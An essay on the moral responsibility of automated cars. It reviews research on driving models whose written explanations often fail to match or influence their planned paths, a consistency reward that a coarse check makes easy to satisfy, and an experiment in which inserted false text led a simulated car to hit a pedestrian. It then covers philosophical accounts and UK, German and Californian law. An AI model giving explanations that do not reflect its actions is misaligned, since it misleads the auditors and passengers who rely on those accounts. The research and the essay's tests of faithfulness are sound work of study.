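A car would have to take in what people say to it before it could weigh a complaint on its merits. Automated cars could not do that in 2017, and Nyholm based his verdict partly on the fact that a car cannot discuss the reasons for and against what it does. Some driving models now write sentences about their driving while they drive. A passenger could ask such a car why it braked and get a plausible answer, but that answer counts against Nyholm's verdict only if it is related to why the car braked.

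### How a model produces words and a path

Engineers call these systems vision-language-action models. The British company Wayve announced an early one, LINGO-2, in 2024. Such models take in camera images along with text or route information, and produce a commentary and a planned path (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026, *Drive the Thoughts*). A later model from Wayve and the University of Tübingen, which drives in a simulator, first writes what the car should do next and why, then predicts a path based partly on those words. Its developers, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), warn in *SimLingo* against testing such models only by asking them questions, since a model's answer may mention a red light while its planned path has the car accelerate.

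The chip maker NVIDIA has released the weights of its Alpamayo models, so outsiders have been able to test them closely. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how the first of them works. A network takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a short explanation, for example that the car is stopping because a pedestrian is on the crosswalk. A second, smaller network, the "action expert", then takes ten steps to refine random numbers into a path for the next 6.4 seconds. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), every layer of the action expert can draw on the images, the text prompt and the explanation. The explanation can therefore influence the path, but the action expert could also produce the path from the images without using the explanation.

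In some other designs, the explanation cannot influence the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes models that produce both from the same visual features. Writing out long explanations is too slow for real-time driving, which gives developers a practical reason to use such designs.

NVIDIA used 700,000 video segments of human driving to teach Alpamayo-R1 to explain itself. For some of them, annotators watched two seconds of video and marked what might matter to the driver. They then watched the next six seconds, chose the driver's decision from a fixed list and wrote a sentence linking the decision to its cause. AI models labelled most of the rest. Alpamayo-R1 so learned the reasons an observer would give for someone else's driving, and the driver's own reasons may have been different.

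In further training, NVIDIA rewarded the model when its words matched its path, and reports that this improved consistency by 37%. The check is coarse because it converts the path into simple actions, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and compares these with the words. If the model writes that it is steering left to give a cyclist room, it gets the reward whether it leaves 0.9 metres or 1.5.

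NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* presents the explanations that the newer Alpamayo 1.5 gives as a way to improve safety audits and build trust. But an auditor can rely on them only if the stated reasons are the ones that determined how the car drove.

### Whether the words agree with the driving

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call a model's reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects the process that chose the action. On 200 samples, they compared Alpamayo models from before and after the last round of training. The later model often planned better paths even where its explanations had not changed or had got worse, so better driving is poor evidence of more faithful explanations.

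The simplest test of faithfulness is whether the explanation matches the path. Yu and colleagues judged 150 explanations from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand, each with its path. A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they cited something that the images did not support. Only 16 of the 42 explanations of lane changes were reliable. Among the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a path that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the other 74. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, but these rates do not describe ordinary driving because the researchers chose their scenes for variety.

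Agreement between a car's words and its path does not show that the words influenced the path, because both may be responses to the same images. Testing for influence requires changing the words and leaving everything else alone. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLADriveBench*, using a simulator with two Alpamayo models and ORION, a model from another team. ORION's words agreed with its driving in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. When the researchers inserted one of ORION's own explanations that had accompanied braking, its planned path shortened by 0.44 metres on average. ORION was responding to the text but not to its meaning, since shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the path by 0.85 metres.

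Alpamayo 1.5 scored lower on agreement, partly because it kept writing that it should slow down even after the car had slowed to a crawl. But the meaning of the words affected its driving. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made it travel 20 metres less in about six seconds. The researchers then put a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text saying the road was clear. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped without the false text. The same text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

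These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road, because NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real video and the simulator's unfamiliar look may have made the model rely more on words. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used recordings of real driving. They replaced the decision in a model's explanation with a different one, and subtracted the effect of merely rephrasing the original. For Alpamayo 1.5, the most effective kind of edit moved the path by 0.64 metres on average, about 19% as much as blanking the cameras. They call this coupling weak, but blanking the cameras is a drastic comparison, and a sideways shift of 0.64 metres would matter greatly to a cyclist.

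Their other result is more worrying for anyone who wants to discuss a pass with the car. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it was going left or right in 155 scenes, but its path ended on the stated side in only 71. The true agreement may be higher, because the researchers judged the side by where the path ended, and a car that edges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. Another model, AutoVLA, ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes. However, inserting a decision from an unrelated scene moved its path only about a centimetre more than rephrasing the original decision did. As with ORION, AutoVLA's path mostly matched its words but wasn't much influenced by their content.

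Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that the model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the video and let the model write a new explanation. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the explanations depend on what the cameras show. But the path did not always change to match. In one case the explanation changed from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left, while the path stayed about the same.

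*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with questions about driving, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 37% correctly, below the 46% expected from guessing, although the researchers marked an answer wrong if they could not parse it. A general-purpose model with the same underlying language network scored 71%, so learning to drive seems to have made Alpamayo worse at answering questions about driving. Across the 13 models, scores on these questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the planned paths. In one scene, the researchers also gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory explanations, and its path did not change. A single scene cannot outweigh the other experiments, but it shows that the words do not reliably influence the path.

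### Criticising a close pass

*Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility* (Yu, Frank and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of vehicle agency, which rank cars partly by their ability to explain themselves. A car at level 3 can explain a detour and negotiate stops with its passengers. At level 4, it can handle ethical dilemmas, form its own goals within limits and justify its decisions. These levels are separate from the levels of automation, so a car with a human driver could rank high if it had a capable enough assistant. The levels describe abilities and give examples, but they don't include a test of whether a justification played any part in the decision it justifies. A car might therefore rank higher than it should if it explained itself well but its explanations had no effect on its driving.

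A judge can test this by criticising the car and watching what it does next. Suppose a car passes a cyclist at 30 mph, leaving a gap of 0.9 metres although the oncoming lane is empty. Britain's Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres at that speed. The judge tells the car that it passed too close, because the cyclist might have swerved round a pothole and the car had room to move over.

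A good reply addresses the swerve and the empty lane. It may admit the mistake, or defend the pass by pointing out a motorcycle that the judge had not noticed. Saying that the car always puts safety first does not count, because it would fit any complaint. To check whether the car is responding to what happened, the judge can make the same complaint about a recording in which a truck fills the oncoming lane. The car should then reply that it had no room to move over and ought to have waited. If it gives the same answer for both recordings, it fails the test.

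**The next passes.** The judge then runs the car through further encounters in simulation and measures the gap.

| Next encounter | Car that ignores the criticism | Car that learned "more room for cyclists" | Car that acts on the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist, oncoming lane empty | 0.9 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Cyclist, oncoming lane busy | 0.9 m | waits behind | waits behind |
| Child on a scooter at the edge of the road | 0.9 m | 0.9 m | at least 1.5 m |
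| Cyclist behind a concrete barrier | 0.9 m | 1.5 m | 0.9 m |

We cannot tell from the first two encounters whether the car has just acquired a new rule or understands the reason for it. We can tell from its response to the child on the scooter, because she may swerve too, although the judge never mentioned scooters. We can also tell from its response to the barrier, which removes the danger while leaving the cyclist in view.

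Each encounter needs repeated runs with and without the criticism, because a model that starts from random numbers will not plan the same path twice. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.15 metres across runs, then with 20 runs of each kind, the difference in average gap has a standard error of about $0.15\sqrt{2/20} \approx 0.05$ metres. A widening from 0.9 to 1.5 metres would then be clear, but one of 5 centimetres could be chance. The judge should also try the criticism with its words shuffled, in case the model reacts to text as ORION did.

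A model like Alpamayo-R1 works from about two seconds of video, so it no longer has a record of the pass by the time a passenger finishes complaining. For the test, the judge can replay the recording and keep the criticism in the text prompt during the later encounters. A car that could answer for its driving on the road would need a memory that kept both the pass and the criticism.

**A bad criticism.** The judge next complains that 1.5 metres was too generous, and that half a metre would have saved time. The car should explain why it disagrees and keep its distance. But a car might reject this complaint only because its makers trained it to refuse anything dangerous, as Renz and colleagues trained their model to reject unsafe instructions. The judge therefore also needs a bad criticism that is safe to follow, for instance that the car should have crawled behind the cyclist for a mile with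 the other lane empty. A car that only screens out danger would agree, whereas one that understands why the gap matters could reply that 1.5 metres was enough and that crawling would hold up traffic for no benefit.

**The stated reason.** Finally, suppose that before the next pass the model writes that it is moving over because the cyclist may swerve, and the judge replaces this sentence with one saying that the usual gap is enough. If the car still leaves 1.5 metres, the criticism in the prompt probably changed the path directly, not through the sentence. If the gap shrinks, the sentence had some influence on the path.

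The trials with the false "road is clear" text showed that a car that acts on its words can also act on mistaken ones. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. A sensible person acts on reasons but also looks at the road, so the judge should not expect a good car to follow every edit. A fair test edits claims that the scene leaves open, such as how likely a cyclist is to swerve, and does not insert claims that the images plainly contradict.

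| Outcome | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| The reply is general and the gap stays at 0.9 m | The car cannot answer this criticism |
| The reply is apt but the gap stays at 0.9 m | The model can discuss the pass, but the discussion does not affect the driving |
| The gap widens for all cyclists and nobody else | The car has adopted a rule |
| The gap widens in the right cases, but the car also gives in to bad criticism | The car responds to being criticised, whether or not the critic is right |
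| The car accepts good criticism and rejects bad, but editing its stated reason changes nothing | The car can tell good criticism from bad, but its explanations do not reveal how |
| The car passes every part | The car probably has the abilities of a responsible agent, at least when passing people on the road |

The published experiments suggest that Alpamayo 1.5 would have trouble with this case. Passing a cyclist involves moving sideways, and the model's words are a poor guide to which side its path will end on. Its consistency training also did not account for the size of the gap, which is what the complaint is about.

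### Obeying a passenger and accepting a criticism

If the passenger had told the car to leave 1.5 metres next time, a wider gap would show only that the car follows instructions. Renz and colleagues trained their model on pairs of instructions and paths. Some of the instructions were to drive into objects, and the model had to follow them in a special mode that never controlled the simulated car. This is good evidence that words can steer a model, but a model that would plan a crash on request is not assessing whether an instruction is a good one.

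An instruction and a criticism can both lead the car to leave a wider gap the next time it passes a cyclist, so the judge needs a situation in which the car would respond differently to each. For example, the passenger could take the remark back without giving a reason, perhaps by saying that the gap no longer matters to her. If the car was obeying her, it has no reason left to keep the wider gap, but if it had accepted the criticism, it would keep it, because a narrow gap is just as dangerous to the cyclist as before. If she instead explains that she misread the recording and the gap was two metres, the car should reconsider, because she has given it a reason to.

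### Whether passing would be enough

On one view, a car that passed all these tests would be a responsible agent within its domain, because it would fit Nyholm's definition for that part of driving. Someone who accepts his functionalist method could not add a further requirement just because the agent is a car.

We also cannot demand that the car's explanations be perfectly faithful, since people's are not. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason. We still hold people responsible, because they act on their reasons often enough and can correct themselves when someone points out a mistake.

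The opposing view is that the car would only be imitating a responsible driver. Sifakis writes that trustworthy agency requires intentional action and the ability to understand the norms that apply to it, as well as behaviour. Foutter and colleagues offer a more technical version of the worry. If a model acts on its stated reasons, its observations, reasons and actions will be consistent with one another. But consistency does not show that the model acts on those reasons, because it can produce consistent explanations while choosing its actions in some other way. This is easy to believe of Alpamayo, which learned its explanations from sentences that observers had written.

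Further tests could check part of this objection. A model that had memorised good answers about cyclists should fail with the scooter, the barrier or a danger its makers had not thought of. Editing the stated reason can also expose some explanations that have no effect on the driving. Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model to keep its observations, reasons and actions consistent, and it responded 1.6 times as strongly to rare, altered scenes as a leading model did. So training can at least make a model's explanations match its driving better.

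The rest of the objection would survive any result, because someone who thinks that understanding requires consciousness rejects Nyholm's method itself.

The phrase "within its domain" may be a greater difficulty. A car can pursue goals in traffic without knowing anything about kitchens, but criticism of its driving can involve more than traffic. The cyclist might complain that the car terrified her because a truck had hit her the year before, or that it had treated her as an obstacle. To answer for its passes, the car would have to judge whether these complaints are fair, and so would need to know something about fear and respect, which matter far beyond the road.

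## Working out which people answer for the car

No car can yet judge complaints about fear or respect, so people have to answer for its driving. Nyholm works out which people by starting from the claim that the car's agency is supervised. His argument has four steps:

- People set the car's goals, from the destination to the traffic rules.
- People with authority over the car supervise how it pursues these goals.
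- An agent that pursues someone else's goals under that person's authority is acting together with that person, even if it does most of the work. This is collaborative agency, as opposed to acting alone.
- If one party to a collaboration starts, supervises and manages it, and is the only party capable of moral responsibility, that party is responsible for what they do together.

### The bank robbery

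Nyholm supports the last step with an example. An adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult watches and would give orders if necessary. We would hold the adult responsible.

He describes two car cases with the same structure. In one, modelled on the 2016 Tesla crash, a person riding in a car on autopilot supervises the driving and would take over if needed. He holds that person responsible. In the other, modelled on the Google crash, the car's designers and makers monitor how it drives and regularly update it to fit their own judgment. He holds them mainly responsible.

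The adult in the robbery starts, supervises and manages it, so the example doesn't show which of these matters. Suppose the adult plans the robbery, gives the child the gun and goes home. The adult is no longer supervising the child, but is at least as much to blame. Suppose instead that a security guard sees the robbery on a screen and lets it go on. The guard is to blame for not stopping it, but did not rob the bank. Starting something can therefore make a person responsible without any supervision, while a duty to supervise brings a narrower responsibility.

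This matters for cars because supervision often lapses. If people were responsible only while supervising, the operator in Tempe, who was watching television, would not have been responsible.

The adult also intends the robbery, which is wrong from the start, whereas nobody intends a taxi to crash. A closer comparison is a child who rakes leaves for her father and breaks a neighbour's greenhouse. The father's blame depends on whether he should have known not to give her a heavy rake next to so much glass.

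### Whether the passenger and the car act together

The philosopher Sebastian Köhler accepts that automated cars have supervised agency, and he agrees with the verdicts in both car cases. But he denies that the people and the car act together.

Two people walking side by side may be there by chance, or they may be taking a walk together. Philosophers of action generally agree that people who do something together share an intention, but they disagree about what that involves. Margaret Gilbert holds that the partners make a commitment that obliges each to do their part and entitles the other to expect it. A car cannot have obligations, so it cannot take part. John Searle holds that each partner has an intention of the form "we intend", which he treats as a basic biological phenomenon, so his account also excludes machines.

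Köhler therefore turns to Michael Bratman, whose account demands less. Applied to a passenger and a car, it has three conditions:

- The passenger intends that the two of them drive home, and so does the car.
- Each intends that they do so because of both intentions, and through detailed plans that fit together.
- All this is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

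On an ordinary trip, the passenger intends to use the car to get home, and the driving system has the goal of reaching an address. Neither needs an intention about what they do together. The first condition fails, and the other two depend on it.

One might object that Bratman has equals in mind, whereas a car takes orders. Scott Shapiro extended the account to chains of command. In his version, one party has authority over the other, and intends the subordinate to adopt her orders as part of his plans and adjust his other plans to fit. The subordinate intends to do this, and both know it. In the San Francisco blackout, a Waymo car that dropped its trip and parked when the company ordered it to came fairly close to adopting an order in this way. But the extended account still requires a shared intention, so the car fails to meet it for the same reason as before. Shapiro prefers a weaker version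 in which the parties only have to accept a shared plan. Köhler replies that a supervised agent need not accept one either.

Köhler leaves open whether engineers could build a machine that meets Bratman's conditions. One sign that a machine met them would be that it helped its partner do her part. Suppose a remote worker is drawing a path around an obstacle when her video freezes. A car that merely uses her answers would wait for the path or follow its own plan. A car with the goal that they solve the problem together might send new images or describe the obstacle. A car can be supervised without doing any of this, so supervised agency is not enough for collaboration in Bratman's sense.

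### Responsibility for a trained animal

In Köhler's view, people are responsible for the car because they use it as an instrument. The car is an agent, but so are many of the animals that people use, such as horses for riding and police dogs for finding drugs. He calls such animals minimal agents, meaning that they act but lack the capacities needed to be morally responsible. When a police dog bites a bystander, we ask whether the people who trained and handled it took enough care, rather than concluding that the dog's agency has left a responsibility gap.

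| | Working dog | Automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's duties | train it well enough for the job, make sure a handler can control it, explain the risks | test it for the roads it will use, build in ways to control it, explain its limits |
| User's duties | protect bystanders, avoid jobs that are too risky, do nothing to make it more dangerous | use it only where it is fit to drive, leave its safety features alone |

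Designers have far more control over a car than breeders have over a dog, so Köhler holds them to stricter standards. The instrument's agency makes no further difference. If a dog and a randomising machine each have a 5% chance of injuring a bystander, using the dog is as hard to justify as using the machine.

Köhler also answers the worry that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. Nobody can predict the moves of a strong chess program either, but they harm no one. Sending out an armed robot without any idea of what it will do is reckless, and whoever does so is responsible for the result. A well-tested car is more like a reliable dog, which may still bite someone. If the risk was low, the possible harm was not too great and everyone took due care, the injury is an accident and nobody is responsible for it. Köhler sees no responsibility gap in such a case, because nobody ought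 to be responsible for an accident of this kind.

He explains the bank robbery in the same way. The adult uses the child as an instrument. But using a child this way also raises moral questions about the child's interests, and current machines probably don't have interests.

### Whether it matters which account is right

Nyholm could reply that he means something less demanding by "collaboration". He decides whether a car collaborates by asking only who set its goals and who has authority over it, and a car that drives someone to the shops meets that standard. His usage fits ordinary speech, since a dog handler may well say that she and her dog work together.

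With this reply he can keep the word, but his advice becomes weaker. He recommends using philosophical analyses of collaborative agency to allocate responsibility, and many of those analyses are about partners who share an intention. The handler's responsibility for a bite depends on how she trained and used the dog, and it would be the same if the dog cared only about biscuits and not about their joint work.

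On both accounts, the same people are responsible in the two car cases, but the accounts can differ when nobody is supervising, as in Tempe. On Köhler's account, the operator and Uber used a dangerous machine without the care it required, and the operator is to blame for her inattention, among other things. Nyholm can reach the same verdict by appealing to the operator's role, but then her role explains the verdict without any need to appeal to collaboration.

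They may also disagree about a crash that is nobody's fault. Suppose a sensor in a well-tested car fails in a way nobody had reason to expect, and the car kills someone. On Köhler's view, this may be an accident. Nyholm thinks the people in charge of such machines bear significant responsibility, and he makes no exception for those who were careful. Köhler's answer is more plausible if "responsible" means "to blame". But the company may still be responsible in the weaker sense that it owes the family an explanation, compensation and a repair to its other cars.

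Köhler's account is better for judging a real car because it still works when nobody was supervising. It also focuses on what people should have done, which an investigator can often find out.

### Several people who are not a team

Another reply came from Roos de Jong, who thinks that responsibility gaps can remain even after we have identified the people involved. The problem arises in one of Nyholm's own cases. A car's owner sends it to the grocery store, while the company that made it monitors and updates it. The owner sets the goal, and the company determines how the car pursues it. The car serves both, but they are not working together. Nyholm admits that it is very hard to say which of them is more responsible, and he doesn't try to settle the question.

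De Jong considers a rule that the company's managers always answer for its cars, but sees two problems with it, both raised earlier by Danaher. The managers might take the full blame for something almost nobody could have foreseen. And several firms may develop the parts and software without a common chain of command, so it may be unclear which managers are in charge. If we instead divide the blame among everyone involved, we have to trace what each of them did, and the shares have to add up to the blame the harm deserves.

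The worry about adding up is less serious than it sounds, because blame is not a fixed amount to be shared out. If two drivers race each other through a town and one kills a pedestrian, both can be fully to blame.

Tracing is harder, and sometimes there may be no individual mistake to find. Suppose ten firms each supply a part that has a probability $p$ of causing a serious crash on any one trip, where $p$ is 1 in 10 million. If the parts fail independently, the probability for the whole car is

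$$1-(1-p)^{10} \approx 10p$$

or about 1 in a million. A fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week will then have a serious crash about every two weeks, although each firm's part causes one only about every 20 weeks. (The numbers are invented.) Each firm may have met a target that looked strict, and the total is unacceptable only because nobody added up the risks.

The company that puts the finished car on the road is in the best position to do the adding, so it is reasonable to give the company that duty before anything goes wrong. De Jong's problem is a good reason to assign duties in advance, but it doesn't show that nobody can hold them.

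### Five questions about one taxi trip

Nyholm offers five questions for finding the responsible people, and adds that ownership and roles also count. Suppose a passenger books a driverless taxi. The operator owns the car, employs remote staff, and buys the driving system from a separate software maker. The car reaches a lane closed off with cones and sends a remote worker a query about whether the lane is open. She wrongly answers yes. The car drives in and injures a road worker.

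| Question | Passenger | Operator | Software maker | Remote worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises and controls the car? | no one expects her to | runs the fleet and can withdraw it | corrects it between trips | handles one request |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | can book it and ask it to pull over | can send it out or call it back | cannot act during the trip | can answer, and perhaps order a stop |
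| Whose preferences about driving style does it follow? | none beyond the destination | where and when it drives | speeds, gaps and the ranking of rules | none |
| Who is better placed to observe its driving? | is on board but need not look | sees records from the whole fleet | sees the records it receives | sees the scene for a few seconds |
| Who understands how it works, at least in outline? | perhaps nobody less | knows what it can and cannot do | knows most | knows how to answer requests |

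The answers do point to different people, as de Jong predicted. But they leave little responsibility with the passenger, who chose almost nothing except the destination.

The question about driving style also affects who can fairly be asked to defend what the car did. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) treats such machines as proxies that decide on behalf of people. A car might be a proxy for its user, or for the designers and regulators who decide how thousands of cars behave.

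In one of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the side of the road. If it stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it kills that person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. She thinks many people would stay in the lane to rule out killing two, even though the expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing lanes, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer who has to settle 100,000 such cases at once can expect 300 deaths if the cars stay in their lanes and 200 if they change lanes, and it would be unreasonable to have them stay.

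Suppose the maker programs the car to change lanes, and two people die. The passenger did not control that choice, and might reasonably have chosen differently for a single trip. So the people who decided for the whole fleet, not the passenger, should defend it. This is a problem for the popular view that users and designers share responsibility for whatever such machines choose.

However, we cannot use the five questions to work out who is to blame for the road worker's injury. Each of the following additions to the story leaves the answers in the table unchanged.

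| What else was true | Who is mainly to blame |
|---|---|
| The images clearly showed the cones, but the remote worker barely looked | the remote worker |
| The operator gave its staff three seconds for each request | the operator |
| The maker knew that its software misread cones, and told the operator it had fixed this | the software maker |
| Road crews had warned the operator about its cars, and it kept sending them there | the operator |

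More than one of these could be true, and then more than one party would be to blame. An investigator can use the questions to work out whom to look at. To choose among those parties, the investigator also needs to know what care each one owed and whether they took it. Köhler's comparison with trained animals helps here.

### When a gap could still arise

Nyholm allows that responsibility gaps are possible. He imagines a military robot that appears out of nowhere and joins a battle, and he accepts that people might one day lose control of machines that they can neither stop nor update. Unlike that robot, cars come from companies, and a company that releases a car knowing that nobody will be able to stop it is responsible for having released it.

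The case of the ten suppliers comes closest to a real gap in responsibility, if no company had the duty to add up their risks. Each supplier had done everything it was asked to do, but the finished car was too dangerous. This gap would come from how people had divided the work, not from the car's agency, and it could arise just as easily with the brakes and tyres on an ordinary car.

Two other situations are easy to mistake for a gap: somebody is to blame but the records that would prove it are missing, or the responsible company has gone bankrupt. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* guards against unpaid claims by requiring a manufacturer to show, before the public can use its cars, that it can pay court judgments for crashes they cause. It can do this with insurance, proof that it can insure itself, or a surety bond, under which another company pays if the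 manufacturer doesn't. The requirement protects victims financially, but Danaher's retribution gap can remain.

### How the law names someone in advance

Legislators in several places have decided in advance who answers for an automated car if it crashes. None of the three systems below treats the car itself as responsible.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it, or its surroundings, with a view to intervening immediately. The Act therefore deals with trips on which nobody is supervising the car from moment to moment. It creates three roles:

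- The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must ensure that the car keeps driving safely and legally.
- The user-in-charge is a person on board who could take the controls but is not driving. This person is generally not guilty of an offence that arises from how the car drives, but must take over when the car properly requests it.
- A licensed operator is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on trips that need no user-in-charge.

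The immunity answers much of Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's complaint that it is unfair to blame people for hazards they could not be expected to catch.

Most of this was not yet in operation in late 2026. The Act requires a statement of safety principles to guide the authorisation of cars, and the statement was still a draft in September, when the industry association ITS UK replied to the government (*Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, 2026). Until cars are authorised, nobody can be a user-in-charge. The government has aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

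A separate permit scheme for passenger services started earlier. According to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the government grants the permits, but in London it needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. Companies hoped to launch by the end of the year. The committee wrote that, as of October, no fully driverless passenger service had started in Europe.

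Germany has had a law for driverless cars since July 2021, but there has been no driverless service to test it. Each car must have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. For example, if the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely and propose a way forward. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly. This arrangement is close to what Nyholm describes, since a particular person has the authority to stop the car. But the car's keeper, the person or company that runs it, has the main duty to compensate victims and must pay up to a legal limit even when not at fault.

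California's newer system is already in use. In April 2026 the state adopted rules that let police report a driverless car's traffic violation to its manufacturer (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). Officers have been able to issue these "notices of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" since 1 July, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog.

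The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, describes the violation as committed "by an autonomous vehicle". That wording makes the car sound like the offender, but only the manufacturer has to act. It must pass the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, and it may dispute what happened. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe.

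A notice is therefore more like a formal complaint than a fine. The pressure on companies comes from what the department can do next, such as limiting the size of a fleet or the places, speeds and weather in which it drives. The department's freeway ban in November was one such limit.

From 2028, local authorities will be able to fine a company up to $10,000 if its car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026)).

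The three systems would treat the taxi trip into the closed lane differently. In Britain, once the scheme is working, the self-driving entity would answer for software that could not recognise the closure, and the operator for the remote worker's mistake. In Germany, the keeper would normally have to compensate the injured worker, whether the software had failed or the remote worker had made a mistake. In California, a police officer who saw the car enter the lane could issue a notice to the manufacturer, even though a person had told the car to go.

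None of these outcomes depends on who deserves the most blame. The careless remote worker might never appear in the legal record, while a company that took every reasonable precaution might have to pay. The UK Act also has criminal penalties for giving regulators false or incomplete safety information, which people can be guilty of whatever kind of agent the car is.
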